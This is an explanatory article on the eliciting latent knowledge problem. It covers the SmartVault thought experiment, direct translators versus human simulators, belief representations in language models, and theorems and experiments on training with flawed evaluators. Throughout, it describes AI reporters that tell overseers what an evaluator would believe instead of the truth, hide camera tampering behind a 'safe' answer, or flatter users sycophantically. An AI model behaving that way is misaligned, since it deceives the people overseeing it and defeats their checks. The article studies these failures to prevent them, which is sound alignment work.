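# Agent-relative belief representations and the human-simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge

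## What is a human simulator, and what is a representation of someone's belief?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed it as an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Trainers can reward only the answers they can judge. A system trained on such rewards may learn to report the truth, or it may become a human simulator, a system that reports whatever a person in the trainers' position would believe. Both kinds of system give the same answers to every question the trainers judge correctly.

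Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, already internally represent what particular people believe, including characters in a story who were out of the room when something important happened. A system that needs a model of the human to imitate human judgment might therefore be able to use one that already exists.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators, which are moving parts that a computer can operate. No human knows how to run the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system runs them. The system's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good the forecasts look, and another model learns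 to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast that model scores highly.

This procedure scores only pictures of the diamond. Some action sequence might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or might tamper with the camera so that it shows a safe diamond whatever happens in the room. The search could well choose such a sequence, because the footage would look perfect. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on adding sensors faster than a powerful search could find ways around them.

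To forecast correctly what a compromised camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. They hope to extract this information by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal processing and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. An evaluator who could trust the answer would reject the bad plan without needing to understand how the tampering worked.

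The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the actuators, any tampering it attempts is visible on the video, and people label the correct answers. The trainers then hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI produces plans that nobody can understand.

### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

To see what such a reporter might have learned, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain facts, its nodes, with arrows running from each fact to the facts that depend on it. Each node carries a table that gives the probability of its possible values, given the values of its parents (the nodes whose arrows point to it). Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

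P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the nodes one has observed and computing the probabilities of the others.

The predictor takes the first part of the video and the action sequence as given, and infers everything else, including the second part of the video. Its other nodes may be as low-level as the voltage on a wire or as high-level as the presence of a diamond. The human has a different net. When labelling the training data, the human sees both parts of the video and the action sequence, infers the remaining nodes, and answers each question using the relevant nodes.

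A direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into the human's nodes, with one function for each human concept. Suppose the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The translator finds the diamond among those points and picks the human value that covers its location. This is a mild case of ontology mismatch, in which the predictor and the human use different concepts to describe the world. In harder cases, nobody knows how to write the function down. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, identified this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

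A human simulator ignores nearly all of the predictor's nodes. It runs the human's own inference on the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted footage, and answers with the result. Christiano and colleagues write that the direct translator fills in the human's net with what the human *should* believe, while the human simulator fills it in with what the human *would* believe after seeing that video and those actions.

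The two can differ widely. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the action sequence looks harmless to the human, who gives the diamond a 90% chance of surviving it. The human also thinks that the camera shows a diamond 99% of the time when one is there, and 1% of the time when none is. Seeing a diamond in the footage then raises the human's confidence to (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01), or about 99.9%. But the predictor's net includes the fact that one of the actions freezes the camera's image, and it gives the diamond a 2% chance of surviving. The frozen camera shows a diamond whether or not one is there, so the footage is no evidence and the probability stays at 2%. When asked whether the diamond is there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. They would have agreed if the camera had worked and the human had been able to follow the plan.

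Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks are not Bayes nets. But they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, and a predictor could reason like a Bayes net, so a method that fails on Bayes nets does not meet their standard. They also expect real networks to do something similar at least part of the time. The argument is a reasonable way to find flaws in a training method, but it does not show how often training would produce a human simulator.

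The two terms are still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training models to behave as if under stronger oversight, uses them to set up the problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prefer "evaluation simulator", because the process that grades the answers need not be human.

### Beliefs that belong to somebody

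The false-belief task is a standard psychological test of whether a child can keep track of another person's belief. In the version Saxe (2008) describes, Sally puts a ball in a basket and goes outside. While she is gone, Anne moves the ball to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Five-year-olds say the basket, because Sally still believes the ball is there, while three-year-olds say the box, where the ball really is.

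The test works only if the belief is false. If Anne had left the ball alone, a child who knew nothing about minds could answer correctly by naming the ball's real location. The easy training cases for a reporter have the same weakness, since the human's belief is true in all of them. The three-year-old gives the real state of affairs when asked about a belief. The feared error in a reporter is the opposite, because a human simulator answers questions about the real state of affairs with what the human believes.

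Saxe also describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in the basket, Anne then moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. Children with autism tend to pass this task but fail the false-belief task, which suggests that reasoning about an outdated record and reasoning about an outdated belief are separate skills, at least in people. In the vault example, footage from a compromised camera is like the outdated photograph, and the conclusion a guard draws from it is the false belief. An internal state that encodes what the camera shows therefore doesn't necessarily encode what anyone thinks.

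Language models can do versions of the task with text. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with public weights on 192 short passages. In each passage, one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it, with the first either present or absent. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the old and new locations as the ending of a sentence such as "John believes the book is in the…". In 14 of the 41 models, John's presence or absence reliably shifted the probabilities in the right direction. The best models reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with about 82.7% for people, and larger models tended to do better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are larger commercial models, made no errors on a related test in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen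 and Han, 2026), in which an observer sees one of two characters paint a cup.

A model can score well on false-belief tests for shallow reasons. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the psychologist Tomer Ullman took a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. The character could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character held a false belief. Later models handle such changes better, but a correct answer alone doesn't show how a model arrived at it. The answer shows an attributed belief, meaning a belief that the model assigns to someone, but only the network's internals can show whether that attribution comes from an agent-relative belief representation, an internal state that encodes what that person takes to be true.

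### True, taken as true, or believed by someone

Suppose researchers find an internal state that seems to encode whether a statement is true. It might track what is actually true, what the model itself takes to be true, or what some given person would believe. Friedl and colleagues define a kind of answer for each. A *truthful* answer gives the actual value of the variable in question. An *honest* answer gives the value that is most probable on the system's own model of the world, so that for every alternative y′,

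Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the system observes),

with both probabilities taken from the system's model. An evaluation simulator gives the evaluator's best guess. ELK asks for honesty, because no training method can make a system report facts it has no means of knowing.

A story from the experiments in Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) illustrates the difference. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap, and in the other she does not. To separate all three, we can add two details that are not in the paper: the events really happened, and the coworker's carton was mislabeled and held soy milk, which nobody wrote down. A model that understands the text would then be in the following position.

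| Version | What is in the pitcher | What the model takes to be in it | What Noor believes is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond | almond | almond |
| Noor misses the swap | almond | almond | oat |
| Noor misses the swap, and the carton had the wrong label | soy | almond | oat |

Ordinary false-belief stories go only as far as the middle row. They separate Noor's belief from the facts, but not the facts from the model's own view. Zhu and colleagues label every statement once from Noor's perspective and once from that of an "oracle", an all-seeing spectator. They interpret internal states that match the oracle's label as reflecting the model's own belief. Their stories cannot establish this, because an internal state that records only what the narrator asserts would match the same label. Philosophers also dispute whether a language model has beliefs of its own.

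### Looking inside the network

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as a field that explains how a network turns inputs into outputs by analysing its internal representations and mechanisms, unlike behavioural testing, which examines only the outputs. Readers need only a few of the field's concepts to follow the experiments on belief.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Its weights stay fixed after training. For each input, the model computes a new set of numbers called activations, and any record of Noor's belief about the milk would have to be in them.

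Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer takes information from this stream and adds its results back in, so the stream carries information between layers (*MURANO*, 2026). By the later layers, the stream at the word "pitcher" may hold a good deal of information about what the pitcher contains and who put it there.

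Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. A head compares a "query" computed at the current position with a "key" computed at each earlier position, and copies more from the positions that match better. Where a head copies from can therefore change without changing what it copies, and vice versa. When a story ends with a question about what Noor thinks, attention heads have to fetch the answer from earlier in the text.

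A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to find out what information they contain. Zhu and colleagues use one of the simplest kinds. If x is the list of activations from one attention head, the probe computes

ŷ = σ(x·W + b)

where W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output is the estimated probability that a statement such as "the milk pitcher contains oat milk" is true from a chosen perspective. Training the probe on Noor's labels looks for her belief, and training it on the oracle's labels looks for the facts of the story. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can recover the information from the activations, as *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) explains. The model itself may make no use of it.

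An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses a representation to produce its answer. In a small example from Steele and colleagues, a model processes "Anna believes the cup is blue" and answers blue when asked what Anna thinks. The researchers then run the model on a matching sentence about a red cup and copy only one small part of the activations from that run into the blue run at the moment of answering. The answer changes to red, so the copied part controls which colour the model reports. That part is usually a subspace, a few directions in the activations rather than a set of individual neurons, and researchers find it by searching for the directions whose exchange works best. A flexible enough search can find directions that change the answer even though the model does not normally rely on them, so Steele and colleagues allow only linear subspaces and compare each effect with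 that of a random subspace.

These tools matter for ELK because, as Christiano and colleagues had already warned, someone searching a predictor for a neuron that tracks the diamond might instead find a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron. They thought it might be possible to identify that neuron by its relationships to other neurons, at least where a single neuron holds the answer. They expected much more trouble where human concepts are complicated functions of the network's internals. Results about story characters don't automatically carry over to this problem, because Noor's name and what she saw are in the text, while the vault's footage includes nothing about the person who will judge it.

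Two questions follow. Is training more likely to produce a human simulator if the predictor already represents what its evaluator would believe? And if such a representation has to link each claim to the person who believes it, could researchers detect a human simulator by finding that the reporter uses this link, even if it has answered every checkable question correctly?

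## Can correct training answers pick out the truthful reporter?

Correct training answers alone do not pick out the truthful reporter. Training adjusts a reporter to lower its loss, a score for how badly its answers fit the labels that people supplied. On a training set without errors, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious which one gradient descent, the standard training method, would find. That depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the labels equally well. A bias towards simple or fast reporters might favour either one.

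When people make systematic mistakes in labelling, there is no tie to break, because the human simulator fits the labels better.

### What ten wrong labels cost

Suppose people label 10,000 vault scenarios. In ten of them, a reflection makes an empty pedestal look as if it holds the diamond, and people answer that the diamond is there. Each answer that differs from its label adds one point of loss. The direct translator uses the predictor's knowledge that the pedestal is empty, so it has a loss of ten, while the human simulator has a loss of zero because it draws the same wrong conclusion from the footage as the people did.

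Errors have this effect only if they are systematic. If the ten wrong labels had been typos, no reporter could have predicted them from the scenarios, and each would have lost ten points.

A strong enough inductive bias could still rescue the direct translator. Let N be the number of labels, ε the share with systematic errors, and m the number of mismatches that a bias towards the direct translator can outweigh. Training then finds the direct translator only if

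εN < m

In the example, εN is 10. Collecting more labels of the same quality makes things worse, since a million would contain a thousand errors. Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody can say how clean the labels must be before knowing the size of what they call the "margin of error". That is one reason they focused on inductive bias and left data errors to an appendix. They note that some other writers regard data errors as the core obstacle.

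### Four remedies and their limits

In the appendix, Christiano and colleagues first propose that trainers stop asking for exact imitation. Instead, a person compares the reporter's answer with an alternative, and the answer is penalized only if it is clearly worse. Arbitrary habits in how people answer then give the human simulator no advantage. Probabilities are harder to judge this way, because if the diamond stays put, that outcome alone does not make a forecast of 10% clearly worse than a forecast of 90%. Christiano and colleagues think they can avoid this problem by having the reporter answer questions about one sampled version of events at a time.

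A confident human mistake would still count against the direct translator. One proposal is therefore to train an AI critic to point out how the human might be wrong. The human may then often make no judgment, which does no harm as long as enough confident cases remain. The proposal's proponents expect the critic's task to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and human judgments. But the critic can only help with mistakes that people recognise once they hear the objection.

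Training with fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the direct translator, trainers can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The error rate in the reflection example is more than ten times too high. But some ways of speeding up learning favour the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that letting the reporter share the predictor's internal machinery is one of them. The hardest cases may need a lot of data anyway, because the direct translator is complex in those cases.

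Trainers could also re-check or discard suspicious labels. If a few wrong labels lead training to favour the human simulator, they should have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in confusing situations. Influence functions, which estimate how each training example changes a model's behaviour, might find them. This works best if the inductive bias already favours the direct translator, because once every error is removed, both reporters fit the labels equally well.

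### What the 2026 theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues proved theorems about the problem. They use causal influence diagrams to describe training. These diagrams extend Bayes nets, whose nodes represent uncertain facts, by adding a node for each decision an agent makes and a node for the score it receives. An arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides, and an arrow into the score marks something the score depends on.

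In the running example, an AI agent reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the temperature and other readings, so the agent can guess at it, but no instrument records it. The developers cannot check answers about sunshine against the facts, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score. Feedback on such questions has to come from an evaluator's best guess, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. The goal of ELK is instead to get the honest answer, which is the agent's own best guess.

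Honesty and truthfulness coincide as goals when the evaluator always knows the truth. Rewarding true answers then encourages honesty even in an agent that is sometimes wrong, because the agent scores best by giving the value it considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues also prove that a capable enough agent with sufficient information is honest exactly when it is truthful.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose the agent can recognise scenes in which a reflection hides an empty pedestal. If the evaluator says "diamond" in 60% of these scenes, the agent scores best by saying "diamond" too, but if the evaluator does so in only 40%, the agent scores best by giving the true answer, even though 40% of the labels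 are wrong.

According to the theorem, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator when the evaluator's mistakes are learnable. "Robustly capable" means that the agent finds the highest-scoring policy in all the circumstances considered. The proof relies on an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper, that an agent this capable must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. The agent can therefore work out both the truth and the evaluator's verdict, and where the two differ, reporting the verdict scores higher. The earlier result requires that the agent's answer affects only the score and that the best policy changes with circumstances. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, which they admit is too optimistic.

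Under the proof's strict standard of honesty, an agent that copies the evaluator's mistake about reflections counts as dishonest even if it gives its own best guess everywhere else. The proof shows that the agent defers to the evaluator where the learnable mistake occurs, but not that it would also defer about some unrelated kind of tampering.

Theorem 5.2 grants the evaluator a perfect record during training. The proof compares two possible goals for the agent:

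U = 1 if the answer is the most probable value of Y, given what the agent sees

Ũ = 1 if the answer equals the evaluator's verdict

As long as the evaluator is right, the same policies maximise both U and Ũ, which Friedl and colleagues call goal-environment ambiguity. If the evaluator errs in some circumstances that training did not include, an agent that maximises U gives the true answer there, while one that maximises Ũ gives the evaluator's wrong answer. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere thus gets a perfect score in training and becomes dishonest later. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce this one. For example, a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's correct labels might afterwards flag all the bugs, or only those that the engineer would notice.

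A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm might output either. Given this premise, it is unsurprising that training might output the bad agent. The theorem's substance is that perfect feedback does not rule that agent out. The theorem gives no probability, so it applies equally to a method that produces an evaluation simulator once in a million runs and to one that does so almost every time.

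Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch. This makes the developers' task easier, so the negative result does not depend on confusion over concepts. If the variables differed, it might not even be clear what an honest answer would be.

The impossibility result applies to training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. If developers could see from a reporter's activations that it uses a model of the evaluator, they would no longer be indifferent between it and an honest reporter. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, but don't propose a particular method. Access to activations isn't enough on its own, because a probe trained only on easy questions could, like any other reporter, learn to predict the evaluator's answers instead of the truth.

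### What students copy from weaker teachers

The agent in Theorem 5.1 has learned everything its feedback rewards. Real training stops well short of that, so only experiments can show how many of an evaluator's errors a model will copy.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a weak model in the human's place. They trained a small model on correct labels, had this "supervisor" label new examples, and trained a much larger "student" on the results. The student could copy the supervisor's mistakes, or it could use what it already knew about the task. They measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

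PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since overtaken. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at GPT-2's level. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of several chatbot responses people would prefer.

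The students did copy mistakes. They often agreed with the supervisor on more examples than it got right, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10% of the examples. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

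Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited data. They reduced copying further by adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few settings, the student matched the truth more closely than its own training labels.

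These results depend heavily on how easily the student can predict the errors in its labels. In one test, the supervisors were simple classifiers that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it barely improved on them. The student did much better than its labels when the researchers instead used correct labels and flipped enough at random to match the supervisors' accuracy.

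A more extreme test added a sentence to every prompt, presenting the supervisor's label as someone's opinion and asking what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. Nearly all of the benefit can therefore disappear when imitation is trivial. The test cannot measure how often training would produce a human simulator, because copying a word from the prompt is much easier than working out what an absent person would believe. Burns and colleagues list the ease of imitation as an important difference between their experiments and the problem they care about, because future models will probably represent human behaviour better than their students represented the errors of a weaker model.

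Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive exactly what a student inherits in a simple case. Their student fits the labels by least squares, using a fixed set of features. With unlimited data, its mean squared error is

A + ‖Pe‖²

Here e is the supervisor's error, Pe is the part of e that the student's features can express, and A is the error that would remain after training on correct labels. In one example with two imagined worlds, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

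If the student's features can express everything, the formula gives A = 0 and Pe = e, so the student reproduces the supervisor's error in full, which is a problem for ELK. A large neural network trained briefly on limited data is very different from this student, which may be why Burns and colleagues saw less copying in larger models. The amount of data seems to matter even for linear students. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) treats the number of teacher-labelled examples as one factor in the student's advantage, alongside the student's width when it has more features than its teacher.

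Li and Cai also construct two worlds that look identical to anyone without correct labels. A student trained on a certain supervisor's answers does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Correct labels can show which world is the real one, and sometimes a few are enough. In ELK, however, these labels would have to cover questions that people get wrong, and trainers have no such labels.

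*Trust Functions* (2026) discards suspect labels by training a neural network to predict, from the weak teacher's hidden states, which of the teacher's labels are correct. The student is then trained on the labels that look most trustworthy. Trainers cannot read a human evaluator's hidden states this way. Even if they had a perfect filter, the two reporters would again fit the remaining labels equally well.

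### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* keeps the flawed feedback but adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data, in the hope that the model's answers will meet that evaluator's standard.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on biased political responses with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and a description in each prompt named the slant. They then described the evaluator as unbiased and tested the model on 1,350 new pairs of prompts that asked for opposite sides of an issue. Another model judged the two responses even-handed in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% after training without descriptions and 49.4% after training with shuffled ones. The extra text alone therefore did not produce the gain. Llama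 scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the damage from the biased data. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training responses, which may have affected the scores.

The other experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B received a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Its reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. The prompt described the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage that rose with s, from 33% to 100%. Since s averages 1, a model without this description earns the same average reward for accepting wrong answers as for rejecting them. A model with the description can learn that accepting wrong answers earns more reward than rejecting them only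 when suggestibility is above about 67%.

The test used a suggestibility level of 0%, which never appeared in training. The rate of false agreement was 21.6% with descriptions, 47.9% without them, and 47.6% with shuffled ones. In six of the nine runs, the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. About half of the training prompts had already rewarded the truth over flattery, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had met, not report something that every evaluator in training would have missed.

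Under this approach, a model may still learn to simulate its evaluator, but the aim is to change which evaluator it simulates. If the model is given a description of an evaluator who sees everything, simulating that person's beliefs gives the truth. An appendix to the paper raises the objection that a model may use the description only to infer which real evaluation process it faces, and discount a description of one that could not exist. The paper argues that models will take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but leaves the question open. In the SmartVault, no training label would come from an evaluator who can see past a frozen camera, so the model would have to infer that evaluator's answers from the answers of people who cannot.

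## Does a predictor that models people make the human simulator easier to learn?

A predictor that models people probably makes the human simulator easier to learn if translation is only moderately difficult, because the reporter can reuse the predictor's model of the human instead of building its own. If translation is very difficult, the human simulator may be easier to learn than the direct translator even if the predictor models nobody. Reusing the predictor's model of the human might also make the direct translator easier to learn, which the usual argument leaves out.

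The usual argument has four steps:

1. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them has to model how people think and act.
2. A reporter that shares the predictor's internal processing can use that model.
3. Using it makes human simulation cheap, since the reporter only has to look up what the person would say.
4. Among solutions that fit the labels equally well, training favours cheap ones.

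The first step depends on the task. A system that predicts how proteins fold has little need to model people, but the SmartVault's predictor has to anticipate robbers, and a language model learns from text that people wrote. The last step would fill a gap in Friedl and colleagues' work. Their theorem about perfect feedback shows that training might produce an evaluation simulator, and a preference for solutions that are easy to learn would be a reason to expect one.

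### From strawberries to stock trades

An early version of the argument concerned accuracy rather than ease of learning. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines teaching an AI what a strawberry is. One person puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever the object looks like a strawberry. The strawberry causes the second person's judgment, which causes the button press that serves as the label.

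Concepts further down this chain fit wrong labels better, as with the ten misleading reflections in the vault or a plastic strawberry that fools the second person. Even an accidental label can be predictable. If the person trips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal, a concept that includes the banana peel can account for the label.

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that understands strawberries before it understands people may learn the intended concept at first. It can learn the better-fitting concept only once it can model its labeller, so good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well.

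In 2021, Christiano published several posts that added an argument about how much new machinery an AI would need to report what it knows. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes an AI that learns to make money and to answer questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when someone asks. Christiano worried that it would instead learn to give whatever answers earn a low loss, for instance by predicting what a human would say. An AI that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, but it may need new machinery to report its own knowledge. This would favour human simulation even if every label were correct.

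A follow-up post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, drops the assumption that the AI has any other use for a model of people. The human and the AI each have a set of possible histories of the world, a probability for each history, and a rule for what the camera would show. Write s for a history in the human's model, P for the human's probabilities, and O(s) for the footage that s would produce, and use the same letters with a prime mark for the AI. Given a question q and footage ω, an idealised human answers with

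HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

and the reporter that Christiano wants would answer with

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here c translates the AI's histories into the human's. The first formula describes a human simulator and the second describes a direct translator, so they give different results when the footage is misleading.

A reporter needs P and O to copy HumanAnswer, and it needs c to give the intended answer. Christiano argued that P and O may well be simpler than c. People arguably form their picture of the world by searching for simple models that predict well, so that picture should have a short description, while no similar process keeps c short. Christiano called this argument shaky and thought c might be simple too.

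Better sensors would make the human harder to copy, because the reporter would have to model everything the human sees. If other AI systems kept inventing new ways to observe the vault, giving the intended answer might become simpler than copying the human. Christiano expected this to help only modestly, since a reporter could probably find a shortcut that skips the details of the sensors.

### Why ARC set reuse aside

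Later that year, Christiano and colleagues wrote in an appendix to their report on ELK that a reporter would plausibly reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, and that this was "almost inevitable" if the two were trained together. But their main argument assumes a human simulator that supplies its own model of the human.

They reasoned that if a method only prevents reuse, the reporter could still learn to model people by itself, which might be simpler than translation. A method that prevents the reporter from modelling people by itself would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably prevent reuse too. A self-sufficient human simulator is also a more general counterexample, because it can arise even when the predictor's task has nothing to do with people. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, another of Christiano's 2021 posts,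 similarly argues that the labelled answers alone contain enough information to infer how the labellers see the world.

An example with invented numbers shows when reuse matters. Suppose we measure each reporter by its description length, the number of bits needed to specify it to someone who already has the predictor. Specifying a model of the human takes 1,000,000 bits from scratch but only 1,000 if the reporter reuses the predictor's model, because the reporter then needs little more than a pointer to the right part of the predictor. Assume also that the labels contain no errors and that training finds whichever reporter has the shorter description.

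| Cost of translation | Winner if the simulator builds its own human model (1,000,000 bits) | Winner if the simulator reuses the predictor's (1,000 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | direct translator | human simulator |
| 10,000,000 bits | human simulator | human simulator |

When translation takes 10,000 bits, the direct translator needs 990,000 fewer bits than a simulator with its own model of people, but 9,000 more than one that reuses the predictor's model. Reuse therefore determines which needs fewer bits. When translation takes 10,000,000 bits, the simulator needs 9,000,000 fewer bits than the direct translator even without reuse, and reuse increases the difference.

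ARC wanted a training method that works in the worst case, so it had to deal with demanding translation, where reusing the predictor's model of people makes no difference. Estimating how often human simulators will arise in practice also requires considering less demanding translation, where reuse could matter a great deal. Reuse also matters for detection, because researchers could locate the predictor's model of people before they train a reporter that relies on it. A self-sufficient simulator's model of the human would instead be in its own weights.

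Description length is only a proxy for how likely training is to find a solution. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a solution's prior probability, so a gap of 9,000 bits would overwhelmingly favor the shorter solution. But gradient descent does not measure description length, and a reporter with a short description could still be hard for it to find.

### Penalties for complexity and computing time

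If training does not favour the direct translator by itself, developers could try to tilt it that way. Christiano and colleagues looked for a suitable regularizer, a term in the training loss that depends on how the reporter works:

total loss = error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels, the two reporters have the same error, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total loss.

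A complexity penalty could favour the direct translator over a self-sufficient human simulator, which has to contain the human's entire Bayes net and a way to do inference in it. The direct translator needs only a function for each human concept. Developers could increase its advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need the whole human model.

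Unfortunately, the human model has a fixed size, while the complexity of translation depends on what the predictor tracks. Suppose someone asks how many people are in the room. Translation may be fairly simple if the predictor tracks solid objects, but it gets progressively more complicated if the predictor tracks molecules, atoms, or the fields of fundamental physics. At some point, translation could take more bits than the human model, even for this one question.

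Christiano and colleagues make this precise with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they explain what they see with familiar objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator must store the rules for how the objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter and faster, even though it does all of the human's inference itself.

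Penalizing computing time works somewhat better. A self-sufficient simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can use inference that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor's net has ten trillion nodes and the human's net stays the same size, the translator may have to consult so many nodes for each answer that it takes longer than the simulator.

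The translator would regain its advantage if the training questions had answers that the simulator could infer only slowly but the translator could quickly look up in the predictor. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because both reporters might fail to decode an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly designed dataset could make translation the faster strategy, and left the question for further research.

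Reusing the predictor's computation would also weaken this penalty. The comparison includes the time the simulator spends working out what the human would believe. If the predictor has already worked that out, perhaps to forecast how a guard will react to the footage, the reporter could look up the belief about as quickly as the fact.

### The robber who settles the belief first

Christiano and colleagues also tried to exploit the order of the predictor's computation, in which the forecast of the video comes last. A direct translator can read the diamond's location from an earlier stage, but a human simulator seems to need the predicted video, since that is what the human will judge.

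They therefore considered penalizing the reporter for all the computation that produces the activations it reads. The penalty would also cover the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could avoid it by reading the predictor's inputs and redoing the predictor's computation itself.

Suppose a robber uses a fake screen to hide the theft of the diamond, and the screen rips on camera long after the robber has left. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the footage will reveal it.

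In other cases, what the human will believe becomes clear before what is true. Christiano and colleagues imagine a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond. The robber leaves no clue that a human could notice, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the robber tampers with the camera, it is still uncertain whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already clear that no human will believe it was.

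The penalty favors reporters that answer sooner. The quickest strategy is to output "safe" after finding a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that the human will believe it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictor needs 40 units of computation to work out the tampering and 90 to work out the theft. The reporter with the shortcut uses 40 units and outputs "safe", while the direct translator uses 90 and outputs "gone".

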